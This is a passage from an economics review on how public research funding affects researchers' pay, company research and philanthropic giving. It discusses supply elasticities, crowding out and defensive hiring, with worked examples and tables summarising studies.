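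New graduates are the slowest source of additional researchers. An engineer needs about four years of training, and a scientist with a doctorate may need ten. Noailly, Webbink and Jacobs, in *Should the government stimulate enrolment in science and engineering studies?*, point out that most Dutch students who start a science or engineering degree don't end up in research.

They also found no sign of the severe shortage of scientists and engineers that many people in the Netherlands believed in. Dutch university graduates in science and engineering earned 9% less than economics graduates in 1996 and 12% less in 2002, whereas a worsening shortage would have narrowed the gap. In a market like that, a government can probably hire more researchers without raising pay much. The same programme would raise pay more if companies were already competing for every qualified applicant, so η can differ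 between two periods in the same country.

Over fifteen years or more, the number of researchers can grow a lot. In Van Reenen's figures, South Korea had 6.3 researchers per thousand employees in 2001 and 15.3 in 2018. France went from 6.8 to 10.9, while Japan stayed at 9.9. These figures are strong evidence that the supply of researchers doesn't stay fixed for long, but they don't give a value for η, because countries also built universities and companies spent more on research for reasons of their own.

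### Estimates since Goolsbee

Measuring η directly requires a change in researchers' pay that is unrelated to how many people want to do research. That rarely happens, so most studies infer η from how a subsidy changed researchers' pay and employment.

The most useful estimate for whole countries comes from Wolff and Reinthaler's *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited*, which uses data on OECD countries from 1981 to 2002. Governments may subsidise research more when companies are already expanding, so Wolff and Reinthaler used instrumental variables, a method that relies only on changes in subsidies that have some outside cause. In the working-paper version, they found that raising the direct subsidy rate by one percentage point led to at least 1% more research employment in the long run. The percentage increase in research spending was 20 to 30% larger than the increase in employment,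 or roughly 20% larger in the published version.

Leaving equipment aside, if the difference is all higher pay, a 1% rise in employment goes with a raise of 0.2 to 0.3%, so η is between about 3 and 5. If labour is 70% of costs and laboratories buy the same equipment for each researcher as before, the raise must be larger to explain the difference, and η is between about 2 and 3.5. Pay capture is 17 to 23% of the extra spending in both cases.

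These values of η could be too high. A company that gets a research subsidy has a reason to classify more of its staff as researchers, which raises the count without adding any research. A country can also hire researchers from its neighbours, which the OECD as a whole can do much less easily. The values could also be too low, because some of the extra spending may have gone on better researchers or more equipment for each of them. In that case, pay for the same work rose less and the true η is higher.

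A Dutch tax scheme in effect pays part of research workers' wages. *Wage effects of R&D tax incentives* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2008) used data on firms from 1996 to 2004 and estimated that pay rises by about 0.1% when the share of the wage that the scheme covers rises by 1%. A later version, *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (Lokshin and Mohnen, 2012), used data from 1997 to 2004 and put the figure at 0.2% in the short run and 0.24% in the long run.

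The share of a subsidy increase that goes to researchers' pay depends on how large the subsidy already was. Suppose a researcher earns €50,000 and the scheme covers 25% of that. The government then raises the share by a tenth, to 27.5%. On the later estimate, pay rises by 2%, to €51,000, and the government contributes €14,025 instead of €12,500. Of the extra €1,525, the researcher gets €1,000, or about two thirds, and the employer keeps the rest. If the scheme had already covered 40% of the wage, the researcher would get about two fifths of the extra money. On the 2008 estimate, the researcher gets roughly between a quarter and a third.

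These shares look much worse for the taxpayer than Wolff and Reinthaler's, but they measure something else. They show how the extra subsidy for each existing researcher is split between the researcher and the employer. They leave out the new people the employer may hire with its savings, so they aren't the share of extra research spending that went to pay.

Lokshin and Mohnen's estimates also don't measure how scarce researchers are. They compared firms that received different rates of support. A firm with more support may pay more because its staff bargain for a share of the money, which they can do even where researchers are plentiful. If the scheme raised pay equally at every firm, the comparison would miss the increase. The pay effect also grew slightly between the short run and the long run. If scarcity were the cause, the effect should have shrunk as more people entered research.

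Fornaro describes a study by Moretti and Wilson (2014), who found that when US states introduced tax credits for research, the credits attracted leading biotechnology scientists and raised employment in the state's biotechnology industry, with no effect on wages. This makes the supply of researchers look extremely responsive, but a state can recruit from the other 49. If every state offered the same credit, most of those moves would cancel out.

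| Study | Place and years | What was compared | Finding | Captured by pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goolsbee | United States, 1968–94 | Wages and federal research budgets over time | Usual estimates of research bought may be 30–50% too high | 23–33% of extra research spending |
| *The effectiveness of subsidies revisited* | OECD countries, 1981–2002 | National research spending and employment | Spending rose 20–30% more than employment | 17–23% of extra research spending |
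| Lokshin and Mohnen (2008) | Netherlands, 1996–2004 | Firms with different rates of support | Pay rose 0.1% for each 1% rise in the share of the wage covered | About 23–36% of extra subsidy per existing researcher, if the scheme covers 25–40% of the wage |
| Lokshin and Mohnen (2012) | Netherlands, 1997–2004 | Firms with different rates of support | Pay rose 0.2% in the short run, 0.24% in the long run | About 41–66% in the short run, on the same assumption |
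| Moretti and Wilson | US states | States with different tax credits | More biotechnology jobs, no effect on pay | None within a state; no national figure |

Only the first two rows deal with what a national government most needs to know, and their estimates are closer than the argument between the two camps suggests. In both, between about a sixth and a third of the extra money goes to higher pay. Goolsbee's range is higher, as one would expect from a study of quick changes in a large country's defence budget.

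Research since 2024 has added little on this point. Most of the studies in Fornaro's review measure spending, patents or productivity. Rao (2016), for example, found that American tax credits raised research spending mostly through wages and intermediate products, but a bigger wage bill can mean more staff or better-paid staff. Reshid and colleagues (2025) examined earnings in a study of grants to small Swedish firms. Small companies that hired people from the grant-winning firms did better afterwards, but those hires earned no more than they otherwise would have. This suggests that firms were not bidding fiercely for experienced staff, though the study covers only one programme in one small country.

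### Raises at small firms that win grants

Employees' pay can rise after their firm wins a grant without the grant money going straight to them. Howell and Brown (2023) tested this with the US Department of Energy's grants to small companies, comparing winners with similar applicants that did not win. The winners' revenue, employment and employees' earnings all grew faster.

According to Fornaro, most of the raise went to people already at the firm, and those who had been there longest gained the most. A shortage of researchers would instead force firms to offer more to newcomers, since they are the ones firms need to attract.

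Howell and Brown's explanation is that these companies had been short of cash and had paid their staff less than their work was worth. An engineer who could earn $100,000 elsewhere might accept $85,000 at a struggling start-up, expecting it to make up the difference if things go well. If the company then wins a grant and raises her pay to $105,000, the public money that year goes to higher pay for the same work. But the expectation of a raise helped the company employ her in the years when it couldn't afford her, and engineers would stop taking such jobs if the raises never came.

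Higher pay can also be a sign that people have become better at their work. Castillo and colleagues (2020), whom Fornaro also discusses, studied an innovation programme in Argentina. Wages rose faster at the companies it supported, especially for skilled workers, and other firms that later hired those workers did better too, apparently because the workers had learned valuable skills.

Neither explanation easily applies to a large defence contractor or a university hospital, which can usually pay its staff on time and mostly hires people who are already trained. Because both studies compare firms with each other, they would also not detect a rise in pay across the whole market.

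### Whether higher pay is waste

A minister with $100 million to spend on research gets less research if $30 million goes to raises. For the country as a whole, most of that $30 million isn't lost, because it moves from taxpayers to researchers, who also pay some of it back in income tax. The loss to the country comes from raising the money through taxes. If each dollar of tax does 20 cents of damage to the economy, for instance, raising the $30 million costs the country $6 million. Van Reenen also objects that the raises are unfair, because research workers already earn more than most of the taxpayers who fund them.

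When other employers have to match the higher pay, they drop some projects. This is a further loss, because nobody gets the value of that research.

However, the raise may be what attracts more researchers. If the supply elasticity η is 3, a country that wants 3% more researchers has to let pay rise by 1%, so that raise is a necessary cost. A better objection is about how much of the money goes to people who would have done the same work anyway. An employer that knew exactly who needed a raise could give it only to them, but a government that increases a research budget pushes up pay for all researchers.

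The same problem makes a general raise an expensive way to keep people. Suppose an institute has 1,000 researchers earning $100,000 each, and 20 leave in a typical year. A 5% raise costs $5 million a year. Even if it stopped all 20 from leaving, it would cost $250,000 per departure prevented. That is too much to keep a researcher the institute could replace in a few months, but it may be a bargain for someone who leads a team of fifteen that would break up without her. Raises for particular people cost far less, unless their colleagues insist on the same.

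It is less clear whether higher pay makes scientists work harder or better. The engineers in Howell and Brown's study may have stayed motivated by the prospect of a future raise, but that depends on how a company pays people, not just how much. When pay rises across the whole market, good and bad researchers alike get the raise, so it gives neither group much reason to do anything differently.

### What scientists will give up pay for

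Pay is only one of the things that draw people into research. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, looked at companies that let their researchers publish in scientific journals and choose some of their own projects. Stern compared different job offers to the same scientist, because comparing pay across companies would be misleading if the best scientists both earn more and have more freedom. The offers with more scientific freedom tended to have lower pay.

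Comparing the pay of different people can easily give the wrong idea of how much they value research work. *How large is the compensating wage differential for R&D workers?* (2009) reports that people in research jobs earned about 3.5% less than others. It also reports preference estimates of 0.19 to 0.22, based on how much pay people said they would give up for a research job or would need in order to leave one. If these are shares of pay, people value research work several times more than the pay gap suggests. Yet Dutch science and engineering graduates in private research earned 5 to 10% *more* between 1996 and 2002 than those in other private-sector jobs, perhaps because companies picked the most able graduates for research.

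Young researchers may also accept low pay because of what they can learn on the job, rather than out of a love of science. This seems to have happened in the Norwegian machinery industry, where scientists and engineers who joined research-intensive firms earned about 6% less in their first year than they could have elsewhere, but more later on.

Still, Stern's finding suggests that public employers have an option companies often lack. A company that lets its scientists publish may help its competitors, but a government institute usually wants its results to spread. The institute therefore loses little or nothing by offering the right to publish, and some scientists will accept that right in place of extra pay the institute couldn't afford.

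Better working conditions help an institute recruit, but they add to the country's research only if they attract people who would otherwise have left research or never entered it. The scientists Stern studied were choosing between research jobs, so his results don't show how many such people there are. If there are many, better working conditions act like a supply subsidy.

### One year and ten years

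No study estimates η for the first year after a budget increase. Goolsbee's range implies an η of about 2 to 3.3 if equipment is ignored, or about 1 to 2 if labour is 70% of costs, but it rests partly on a defence build-up that lasted four years. Over a single year η should be lower, because employers have barely had time to recruit abroad and no student has graduated in response. A cautious planner could assume 0.5 to 1. Ignoring equipment, half to two thirds of a sudden budget increase would then go to higher pay in the first year.

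Wolff and Reinthaler's results point to an η between about 2 and 5 over ten years. New graduates can explain only a small part of that, at least in fields where researchers need a doctorate. On Blume-Kohout and Clack's figures, a lasting 1% raise would attract extra biomedical students, but they would add less than 0.5% to the workforce by the tenth year. The rest would have to be people who move from other jobs, stay in research longer or come from abroad.

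That is plausible for business research, where many engineers could do the work without a doctorate, but the top of the range looks too high for a large country or one that restricts immigration. An η between 2 and 4 is a safer assumption, and it means a fifth to a third of the extra money goes to higher pay.

For a permanent 10% increase in the research budget, these ranges give the following split, again without equipment.

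| | Rise in pay | Rise in researcher numbers |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 5–7% | 3–5% |
| After ten years | 2–3% | 7–8% |

Most of the first-year raise therefore disappears over the following decade, as research pay grows more slowly than pay elsewhere. People who switched careers because of the raise may feel cheated, even though the government never cut its budget. Spreading the increase over several years would avoid much of this.

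These ranges are for researchers in general. A government that needs people with ten years' experience in a particular specialism can't train them in less than ten years, and Myers's results suggest that it would have to pay heavily to attract established scientists from other fields. For these specialists, the split could stay close to its one-year level for most of the decade.

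## Whether public money displaces company research

When a public laboratory recruits scarce specialists, many of them come from companies. The companies may then do less research, or they may spend more on it, either because they must pay more to keep their staff or because the public laboratory has discovered something worth developing. Spending figures don't separate more research from higher pay, so David and Hall used a simple model to distinguish them.

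### A fixed number of researchers

The model covers a period too short for anyone to train. A country has L researchers, of whom companies employ L_P and the government L_G:

L = L_P + L_G.

The government sets a research budget, G, and hires as many people as it can at the going rate of pay, w:

G = w × L_G.

Companies start with their most profitable projects, so each further researcher is worth less to them than the one before. They stop hiring when the next one would cost more than he or she brings in. Pay therefore depends on how many researchers companies employ,

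w = f(L_P),

and it is higher when they employ fewer.

If the government raises its research budget, it has to hire researchers who already work for companies, and companies give them up only when pay rises. So in this model public money always raises pay and reduces the number of company researchers. Companies' research spending, w × L_P, can still increase because they pay more for each researcher they keep.

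Public money can raise or lower companies' research spending, depending on ε (epsilon), the percentage by which researchers' pay changes when the number of company researchers rises by 1%. ε is always negative. If it is −2, companies that lose 1% of their researchers pay the rest 2% more, so their spending rises by about 1%. If it is −0.5, pay rises by only 0.5% and their spending falls. Spending rises if ε is below −1, which means that companies find it hard to do without researchers and will pay a lot to keep them.

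Suppose companies employ 800 researchers and the government 200, all at $200,000 a year. The government then raises its budget by half, from $40 million to $60 million.

| | Pay | Company researchers | Public researchers | Company spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the increase | $200,000 | 800 | 200 | $160 million |
| After, with ε = −0.5 | $211,400 | 716 | 284 | $151 million |
| After, with ε = −1 | $220,000 | 727 | 273 | $160 million |
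| After, with ε = −2 | $232,500 | 742 | 258 | $172.5 million |

With ε at −1, about 73 researchers move to the government and company spending stays the same. With ε at −2, companies lose 7% of their researchers and do less research, but spend 8% more on it. The country still has 1,000 researchers. Because the government has added $20 million and companies another $12.5 million, an economist who had only the spending figures might wrongly report that each public dollar had brought in 60 cents of private research.

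The error can also go in the other direction. With ε at −0.5, company spending falls by about 5%, but the number of company researchers falls by 10%. Either way, spending alone doesn't show how much research companies have gained or lost, so a study needs a count of researchers or a good measure of their pay.

David and Hall expected company spending to rise mainly in countries where companies do most of the research, such as Japan, and to fall in poorer countries where the government does most of it. That follows if f is linear, because ε then becomes more negative as companies employ more people. If ε is the same everywhere, the size of the private sector affects how much company spending changes, but not whether it rises or falls.

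### What public research does for companies

The analysis so far leaves out any discoveries by public researchers that companies could use. David and Hall list several ways such discoveries, or just the prospect of them, could change what companies do.

A public programme can encourage company research by signalling future demand. In the 1970s the US Energy Department's research on solar power and methanol fuel stimulated company research in the same fields. Companies could reasonably expect the government to help bring the technology into use later. Companies may also start exploratory projects before public laboratories produce results, because they need their own people in the field to understand the findings. Public programmes also train people whom companies can hire later, as happened when the big space and defence projects shrank.

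But the same expectations can discourage companies from doing research. A company may postpone a long-term project because it expects to get the results free, or drop one because its competitors would get them too. A government contract can pay for research that the company would have had to do anyway to make products for other customers. Even training has a drawback if doctoral students become like their professors and are less useful in a company.

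Cutting university research isn't a safe way to help companies either. Companies could hire researchers for less at first, but if able people then avoided university careers, the next generation would get worse teaching and make fewer basic discoveries. Company research would then become less profitable and could shrink along with public research.

In a second version of the model, David and Hall divide public researchers into those who do applied work similar to companies' work, for example in the defence industry, and those whose basic research makes company researchers more productive. If the total number of researchers is fixed, a bigger public budget still takes researchers from companies, however useful the basic research is.

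Moving public money from applied to basic research, without raising the budget, has the opposite effect. Company researchers become more valuable, which raises researchers' pay. The public budget then employs fewer people, and companies hire the rest. In a country where the government funds 36% of research, David and Hall's estimates imply that raising the basic share of its research budget by a tenth, say from 40% to 44%, would give companies about 1% more researchers and raise their research spending by a little over 3%.

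They cite two studies of narrow fields that are consistent with this. Leyden and Link looked at a US standards agency's work on optical fibres, and Andrew Toole at the NIH's research on particular categories of drugs. In both cases public and company research seemed to grow together. David and Hall point out that narrow fields come closest to having a fixed number of researchers, since few people can switch into one quickly. But spending figures are also least reliable in these fields. If a drug company's budget for cancer research grows after the NIH expands its own, some of the growth may be the cost of keeping its researchers.

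### What US pay implies about company research

Goolsbee's wage data can be used to estimate how many researchers American companies lost. David and Hall interpreted his results to mean that a 10% rise in federal research spending raised scientists' and engineers' pay by 2.2% in the short run. They inferred a smaller rise, about 1%, over several years.

If the number of researchers is fixed, total spending on them can rise only as fast as their pay. In the late 1960s, when Goolsbee's data begin, the government funded about 60% of US research, so a 10% increase in its budget would by itself have raised national research spending by 6%. But pay rose by only 2.2%, so the total could rise by only that much. Companies must therefore have cut their spending by 3.8% of the national total, or more than 60 cents for each extra public dollar. By the mid-1990s the government funded about 36%, and the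 same calculation gives a cut of about 40 cents.

This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that nobody enters research. Suppose η, the supply elasticity of researchers, is 1, the top of the range that a cautious planner might assume for the first year. A 2.2% raise then brings in 2.2% more researchers, and total spending on them rises by 4.4%. In the mid-1990s that would have been more than the 3.6% that the government added, so company spending would also have risen, by about 1%. But companies would have had about 1% fewer researchers, because the government would have hired more people than had entered research.

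In the longer run, a 10% budget increase raises pay by about 1%, so the government can hire roughly 9% more people. If the government's share of research is 36%, those hires equal 3.2% of the country's researchers. Companies avoid losing researchers only if the total grows by at least that much, which requires an η of at least 3.2. If the share is 60%, η must be at least 5.4. The evidence on the supply of researchers pointed to an η between 2 and 4 over ten years, so for much of this period federal spending probably left companies with fewer researchers than they would otherwise have had.

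That conclusion is tentative because David and Hall inferred the long-run effect on pay from a different figure in Goolsbee's study, and they called the whole exercise conjectural. Their short-run calculation suggested that company spending would fall as public spending rose, but they noted that many studies of the United States had found that company spending rose with public spending.

The calculation does not apply well to other countries. In Japan the government funded less than a fifth of research in the early 1990s, and in 1996 it approved a large expansion, much of it for universities. David and Hall thought this would displace little company research. By the same arithmetic, Japanese companies would have kept as many researchers if η were about 1.8. But η would have to be higher than that, because a 10% increase in a small public budget adds little to the demand for researchers. It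 should therefore raise pay by less than it did in the United States, so fewer people would enter research. Japan's economic troubles disrupted the expansion before anyone could see whether it displaced company research.

### Studies of company spending

David, Hall and Toole (1999), in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?*, reviewed the statistical studies of how company research responds to public money. There were already more than 50 papers, and many contradicted each other, partly because economists were studying different things, from single firms to whole countries and from defence contracts to university grants. But even if the papers had all studied the same policy, counting those for and against crowding out would be weak evidence, because most measured spending. In the example above, companies lost researchers in every row, but papers that measured spending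 would reach different conclusions depending on ε.

Scott Wallsten found that small US companies used research grants in place of other funds. The way companies and officials choose projects probably explains this displacement. A company has good reason to apply with its best idea, and an agency that needs successes to show Congress has good reason to fund it, but that is also the idea the company was most likely to pay for itself. The market-wide pay effect can't explain the displacement, because companies with and without grants hire researchers at the same pay.

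Josh Lerner found that companies with grants from the same programme grew faster than similar companies without them. This doesn't contradict Wallsten's finding, because Lerner measured sales and employment, while Wallsten measured research spending. A company that puts $300,000 of public money into a project it had already budgeted for frees $300,000 of its own money for marketing or a sales team. Investors may also take the grant as a sign of quality. The company then grows without doing the additional research that a research budget is meant to fund.

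As with the NIH's grants, public money for larger companies tends to go to fields that already attract private money. David and Hall argued that economists needed to study sudden policy changes to separate the effect of public money from this tendency.

Defence budgets rise and fall with wars and foreign threats more than with the prospects of any civilian industry. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, therefore used them to study industries across the OECD and firms in France. They related company-funded research to the government's earlier research spending in the same industry or firm, using only the part of that spending predicted by defence research. If a military build-up sends more research money to aerospace than to food processing, for example, they can see whether aerospace companies then spend more of their own.

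In the working-paper version, a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by 4.3%. The dollar amount depends on how companies and the government split the funding beforehand. In an industry where companies fund 80% of research and the government 20%, each extra public dollar would bring in about $1.70 of company money. If each funded half, an extra public dollar would bring in 43 cents.

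Moretti and colleagues also looked at jobs and pay. Their results suggest that companies employed more people on research and weren't just paying the same staff more. A rough calculation using Goolsbee's figures supports this. If a 10% increase in public money raised pay by 2.2%, higher pay would account for about half of the 4.3%, and companies would still have about 2% more researchers. The calculation assumes that pay in a single industry responds to that industry's public funding in the same way that national pay responds to the federal budget, which may not be true.

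This is the best evidence that public money brings in company research. Like the comparisons of firms, though, it doesn't show that a country gets more researchers, because aerospace companies can hire engineers from carmakers. The finding applies more to a government that directs money to a few industries than to one that raises its whole research budget.

It also doesn't show how valuable the extra research was. Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting rise in national productivity after increases in US defence research, though their estimate was very imprecise. Companies may do more research in response to defence money because they hope to win production contracts, whether or not anyone else can use what they learn.

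### Hiring researchers to keep them from rivals

A company may also hire a researcher partly so that nobody else can. In *Defensive Hiring and Creative Destruction* (2025), Fernández-Villaverde, Yu and Zanetti argue that established companies do this to make research more expensive for start-ups that could put them out of business.

In the model, a start-up enters the market only if its chance of success, multiplied by the value of success, covers its researcher's pay. Suppose success is worth $2 million after entry costs, and a researcher costs $200,000. The start-up then needs at least a 10% chance of success. If an established company pushes pay up to $240,000, the minimum rises to 12%, and start-ups with chances between 10% and 12% don't enter.

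The established company also has to pay its own researchers more. If it has 100 of them, a $40,000 raise costs $4 million a year. Suppose the company is worth $1 billion and the raise cuts its yearly risk of losing everything to a start-up by one percentage point. The raise then saves the company an average of $10 million a year, so it is worthwhile. With 500 researchers, the raise would cost $20 million a year, and the company would do better to hold pay down, as economists usually expect a dominant employer to do.

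Defensive hiring therefore suits a company with a valuable business and relatively few researchers, which Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues think describes the top US technology companies. It also works best when η is low, because higher pay then draws few new people into the field, and almost every researcher the company hires is one that a start-up can't hire.

If companies hire researchers defensively on a large scale, higher company research spending isn't always beneficial. A public programme that helps start-ups could lead established companies to hire more researchers in response. Total research spending would rise, which would look like crowding in, but part of the money would go on keeping researchers away from more productive work. A general tax credit would subsidise this practice. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues recommend that governments subsidise new companies and tax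 established ones to make defensive hiring less attractive.

The evidence for this is indirect. The study used US patent applications from 1970 to 2019, which name more than seven million inventors, and estimated the value of patents from how share prices moved when companies received them. When patents in a field became 1% more valuable, inventors' work in that field increased by only 0.14%. The figure was 0.17% up to 1995 and 0.07% afterwards, which the study interprets as a sign that the supply of researchers has become less responsive.

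These much smaller numbers aren't directly comparable with an η of 2 to 4, because they cover only moves between fields, such as from organic chemistry to electronics, and leave out people who enter research from other work. They also use the value of patents in place of pay, on the assumption that inventors' pay rises in proportion. If a 1% rise in the value of a patent raises an inventor's pay by only 0.1%, then 0.14 becomes an elasticity of 1.4. With actual wages, the estimate was about 2.6 for research occupations and 20 for all others. The margin of error on the 2.6 includes zero, so the comparison suggests that researchers respond less than other workers but doesn't establish by how much.

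Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues also found that fewer new companies appeared in industries where established ones had been spending more on research. In their regressions, a 10% increase in that spending was associated with a rate of new-firm creation about 0.07 percentage points lower over the next five years. (Their text gives an effect a hundred times larger, apparently because they misread a coefficient on a logarithm. That isn't plausible, since new firms make up only about a tenth of all firms.) The link was stronger in industries where inventors responded less to the value of patents.

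Defensive hiring would produce that pattern, but so would other things. As an industry matures, for example, its big companies may do more research while start-ups lose interest, even if no company is hoarding scientists. Companies that do more research also tend to survive longer, though by less than a month for each 10% of extra spending, and strong companies would both spend more and last longer anyway. None of these tests provides direct evidence of companies hiring people they don't need.

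The damage is modest even in the model. When Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues lower the supply elasticity from 0.17 to 0.07, the established companies' share of researchers rises from 48% to 55%, and researchers' pay advantage over production workers rises from 12% to 18%. The higher pay draws some people into research, which offsets part of the harm. As a result, yearly growth falls only from 1.30% to 1.27%. The model assumes that established companies are much worse at research than the start-ups they keep out. If they were better at it, the same hiring would raise growth.

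### Whether displacement is always bad

David and Hall asked whether displacement is always the policy failure that economists usually consider it, since some of the research that companies give up may be worth little to the public.

Suppose two companies are racing to develop nearly the same drug, and each spends $50 million. Patients will get the drug whichever company wins, so the second $50 million may only bring it forward by a few months. Each company still has good reason to spend the money, because the winner takes most of the profit. Patients would therefore lose very little if a public institute hired away half of one company's team, even though that company would lose a great deal.

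David and Hall saw a similar problem in information technology, where companies put much of their research into rival versions of the same basic system, each hoping its own would become the standard. No version was clearly better, and customers put off buying until they knew which would win.

Still, they were unwilling to defend displacement on these grounds. Theorists had described such races much more fully than anyone had measured them. The limited evidence suggested that one company's research seldom reduces its competitors' returns much, because they also learn from it. In simulations, Charles Jones and John Williams found that an economy as a whole was quite unlikely to do too much research, except when interest rates were very high and further research had very little to offer.

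A government that wanted to displace only wasteful research would also have to know which fields had too much of it, and to do the work at least as well as the companies it replaced. David and Hall thought the government would do better to make the race less profitable. It could weaken copyright and patent protection for dominant standards, or design tax credits that pay less for each additional dollar of research.

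They made an exception for research that a government does to keep a discovery open to everyone. In the mid-1990s, when a company was trying to patent fragments of gene sequences, the NIH experimented with doing such research and patenting the results first. An agency in that position only has to know that a discovery would be worth more to the public if anyone could use it, and doesn't have to judge whether the field has too many researchers.

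## Whether public money displaces philanthropy

Charitable foundations also pay for research so that everybody can use the results. Most donors want the work done and don't expect a profit, so they may spend their money on something else if a government pays for it.

### Why donors might give less or more

*Does Government Funding Change Behavior?* (Payne 2009) reviews the economic theory of giving. Suppose a group of donors gives $1 million a year to malaria research and cares only about the total that laboratories have to spend. If the government taxes them an extra $1 million and gives it to the same laboratories, the donors can cut their gifts by $1 million, and both they and the laboratories will have as much money as before. Donors who also enjoy giving will cut their gifts by less.

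Recipients may also raise less private money once they have public funding. Andreoni and Payne studied more than 8,000 social service charities and found that each dollar of government money reduced donations by about 72 cents. Donors' own decisions explained at most 30% of the drop, and the rest came from charities fundraising less after they received a government grant. A scientist with a large federal grant similarly has little reason to spend months applying to foundations.

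Public funding may reduce the amount of research donors buy even if they give as much as before. If a public programme raises researchers' pay by 5%, a foundation with the same budget can employ about 5% fewer of them, a loss that donation figures don't show.

Public money may also lead donors to give more. Few donors can judge a proposal in immunology, but they can see that a panel of scientists chose it for a federal grant. Public money may also pay for equipment and training that a laboratory needs before it can use a small gift well. If the government has already bought a $2 million microscope, a donor can fund an experiment that uses it for $100,000. Some public funders match private gifts, which encourages giving because each donated dollar brings in a public one. Matching achieves less if the university meets the requirement with gifts it would have received anyway.

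### What the studies of universities found

Proposals to cut US science budgets in the 1990s raised the question of whether private money would replace federal money. Diamond (1999), in *Does Federal Funding "Crowd In" Private Funding of Science?*, used national totals for 1953 to 1995 and found no sign that federal money had displaced private money. He called the result preliminary, and caution is warranted because the data provide only 43 annual values, and anything that made both kinds of funding grow, such as a richer economy, would make them look like complements.

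Later economists compared universities, which creates a similar problem because a university that hires a famous biologist will probably attract both more federal grants and more gifts. In a 2001 study, Payne therefore used only the part of federal funding that she could predict from things unrelated to donations. An extra federal dollar raised private donations by about 65 cents at research universities. It lowered them by 9 cents at universities that award master's degrees but no doctorates, and by 45 cents at liberal arts colleges.

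*Federal Life Sciences Funding and University R&D* (Blume-Kohout, Kumar and Sood, 2009) isolates the effect of federal money in another way, using the fact that each university relies on some NIH institutes more than others. Suppose a university got 40% of its NIH money from the cancer institute in 1997. If Congress later raises that institute's budget by 10%, the university can expect about 4% more from the NIH, even if it hasn't hired any prominent researchers. The paper uses this method to predict the NIH funding of 272 universities from 1998 to 2006. An extra federal dollar for the life sciences led to 33 cents more from other sources the following year.

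The most detailed study, *The Domino Effects of Federal Research Funding* (Lanahan, Graddy-Reed and Feldman, 2016), covers 3,460 academic fields, each roughly a department, at 266 universities from 2010 to 2014. A 1% rise in a department's federal money was associated with a rise of 0.41% in its research money from nonprofit organisations, 0.47% from industry and 0.22% from state and local government.

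These percentages amount to little money, because federal agencies paid for 63% of university research and nonprofits for only 5 to 6%. An extra federal dollar was therefore associated with 3 or 4 cents more from nonprofits. The amount was larger in the life sciences, at about 6 cents in public universities and 8 cents in private ones.

| Study | Data | Private money counted | Change per extra federal dollar |
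|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | US totals, 1953–95 | Industry funding or academic spending | +62 or +8 cents, according to later papers |
| Payne | US universities | Private donations | +65 cents at research universities, −9 at master's universities, −45 at liberal arts colleges |
| Blume-Kohout and colleagues | Life sciences at 272 universities, 1998–2006 | All non-federal research money | +33 cents |
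| Lanahan and colleagues | 3,460 university departments, 2010–14 | Research money from nonprofits | +3 to 4 cents |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the gap between 4 cents and 65 probably comes from what each study counted. Blume-Kohout and colleagues included money from companies, states and the universities themselves, so philanthropy can account for only part of their 33 cents. Lanahan and colleagues missed a lot of philanthropy because they left out the universities' own research money, which was 19% of the total and comes partly from gifts and endowments. Murray estimates in *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* that philanthropy provides almost 30% of research funds at leading universities.

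The two papers that cite Diamond may also be quoting results for different funders. Lanahan and colleagues give his estimate as 62 cents of industry funding, while Blume-Kohout and colleagues give it as 8 cents of academic spending.

The effect also depends on the type of university, though the findings seem to conflict. Payne found that donations fell at colleges that do little research. Blume-Kohout and colleagues found the largest gains at lower-ranked universities and those without doctoral programmes, where outsiders learn more from a federal grant than they would at Harvard. But their data covered only universities that already had NIH money in 1997, and counted only research funding. Someone who gives to a small college because of its teaching learns nothing useful from a research grant, and may conclude that the college needs less help.

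The link between federal and nonprofit money also varies by field. In Lanahan and colleagues' data, nonprofit money rose with federal money in the life sciences and the social sciences, but they found no consistent link in engineering or the physical sciences. In mathematics and computer science, they found a link only among the best-funded quarter of departments, where a 1% rise in federal money went with a 1.06% rise in nonprofit money. The margin of error on that estimate is wide enough that the true figure could be close to zero.

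Method makes less difference. When Lanahan and colleagues used a simpler comparison of each department with itself over time, their estimate for nonprofits fell from 0.41% to 0.27%. This drop is large, but much smaller than the gap between their result and Payne's.

Their result failed a standard statistical test of the method, although that test is unreliable for models as complicated as theirs. They also don't claim to have shown cause and effect. About 30% of the nonprofit funding entries were zero, and they replaced each zero with $1 to take logarithms. A department that wins its first $100,000 from a foundation then counts as having grown by the same proportion as one that goes from $100,000 to $10 billion. The estimate may therefore depend heavily on how many departments won a first grant.

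Philanthropy can also attract government money. Cynthia Friend, the president of the Kavli Foundation, says that researchers need a proof of principle before they can win federal funding, and foundations often pay for it. In a study that ignores which grant came first, the federal grant will then appear to have attracted the donor.

### Donors who move to another topic

Most of this research tracks money from the recipient's side. As Payne points out about charities, an organisation's accounts show that a donor has left, but not whether she has stopped giving or found another cause. If a foundation moves its money from malaria research to snakebite research because the government has taken over malaria funding, malaria researchers lose a donor, but total philanthropic funding for science doesn't fall. That total does fall if the foundation gives the money to a food bank instead.

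Comparing universities that win federal grants with those that don't can suggest that the grants attract or displace philanthropy even when total giving hasn't changed. Suppose a foundation spends a fixed $10 million a year on research, split equally between two universities, and one of them wins $10 million in federal grants. If the foundation is impressed and moves $2 million to the winner, the winner gets $7 million from the foundation and its rival gets $3 million. An economist who compares them finds that each federal dollar attracted 40 cents. If the foundation instead decides that the winner now needs less help and moves $2 million to the rival, the economist finds that each federal dollar displaced 40 cents.

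A foundation that pays out a fixed share of its endowment each year can respond to public grants only by changing where its money goes. For such donors, even Payne's 65 cents could all be gifts that would otherwise have gone to another university. Individual donors can more easily change how much they give, and there is some evidence that they do. Gannaway, Heutel and Price (2023), in *Research Grants Crowding out and Crowding in Donations to Higher Education*, examined every private gift to one large public university between 1938 and 2012. Grants from the National Science Foundation led to more gifts, but smaller ones on average. Perhaps the grants impressed new donors and made existing donors feel less needed, but the average would also fall if the new donors made small gifts.

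A government that only wants more malaria research should count the foundation's move from malaria to snakebite as a loss. A government that cares about research in general may welcome the move, because many foundations deliberately look for topics that nobody else will fund, and its malaria grant has indirectly paid for snakebite research. But if snakebite research needs the same scarce specialists, the two funders will still bid against each other for them.

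### When the public money stops

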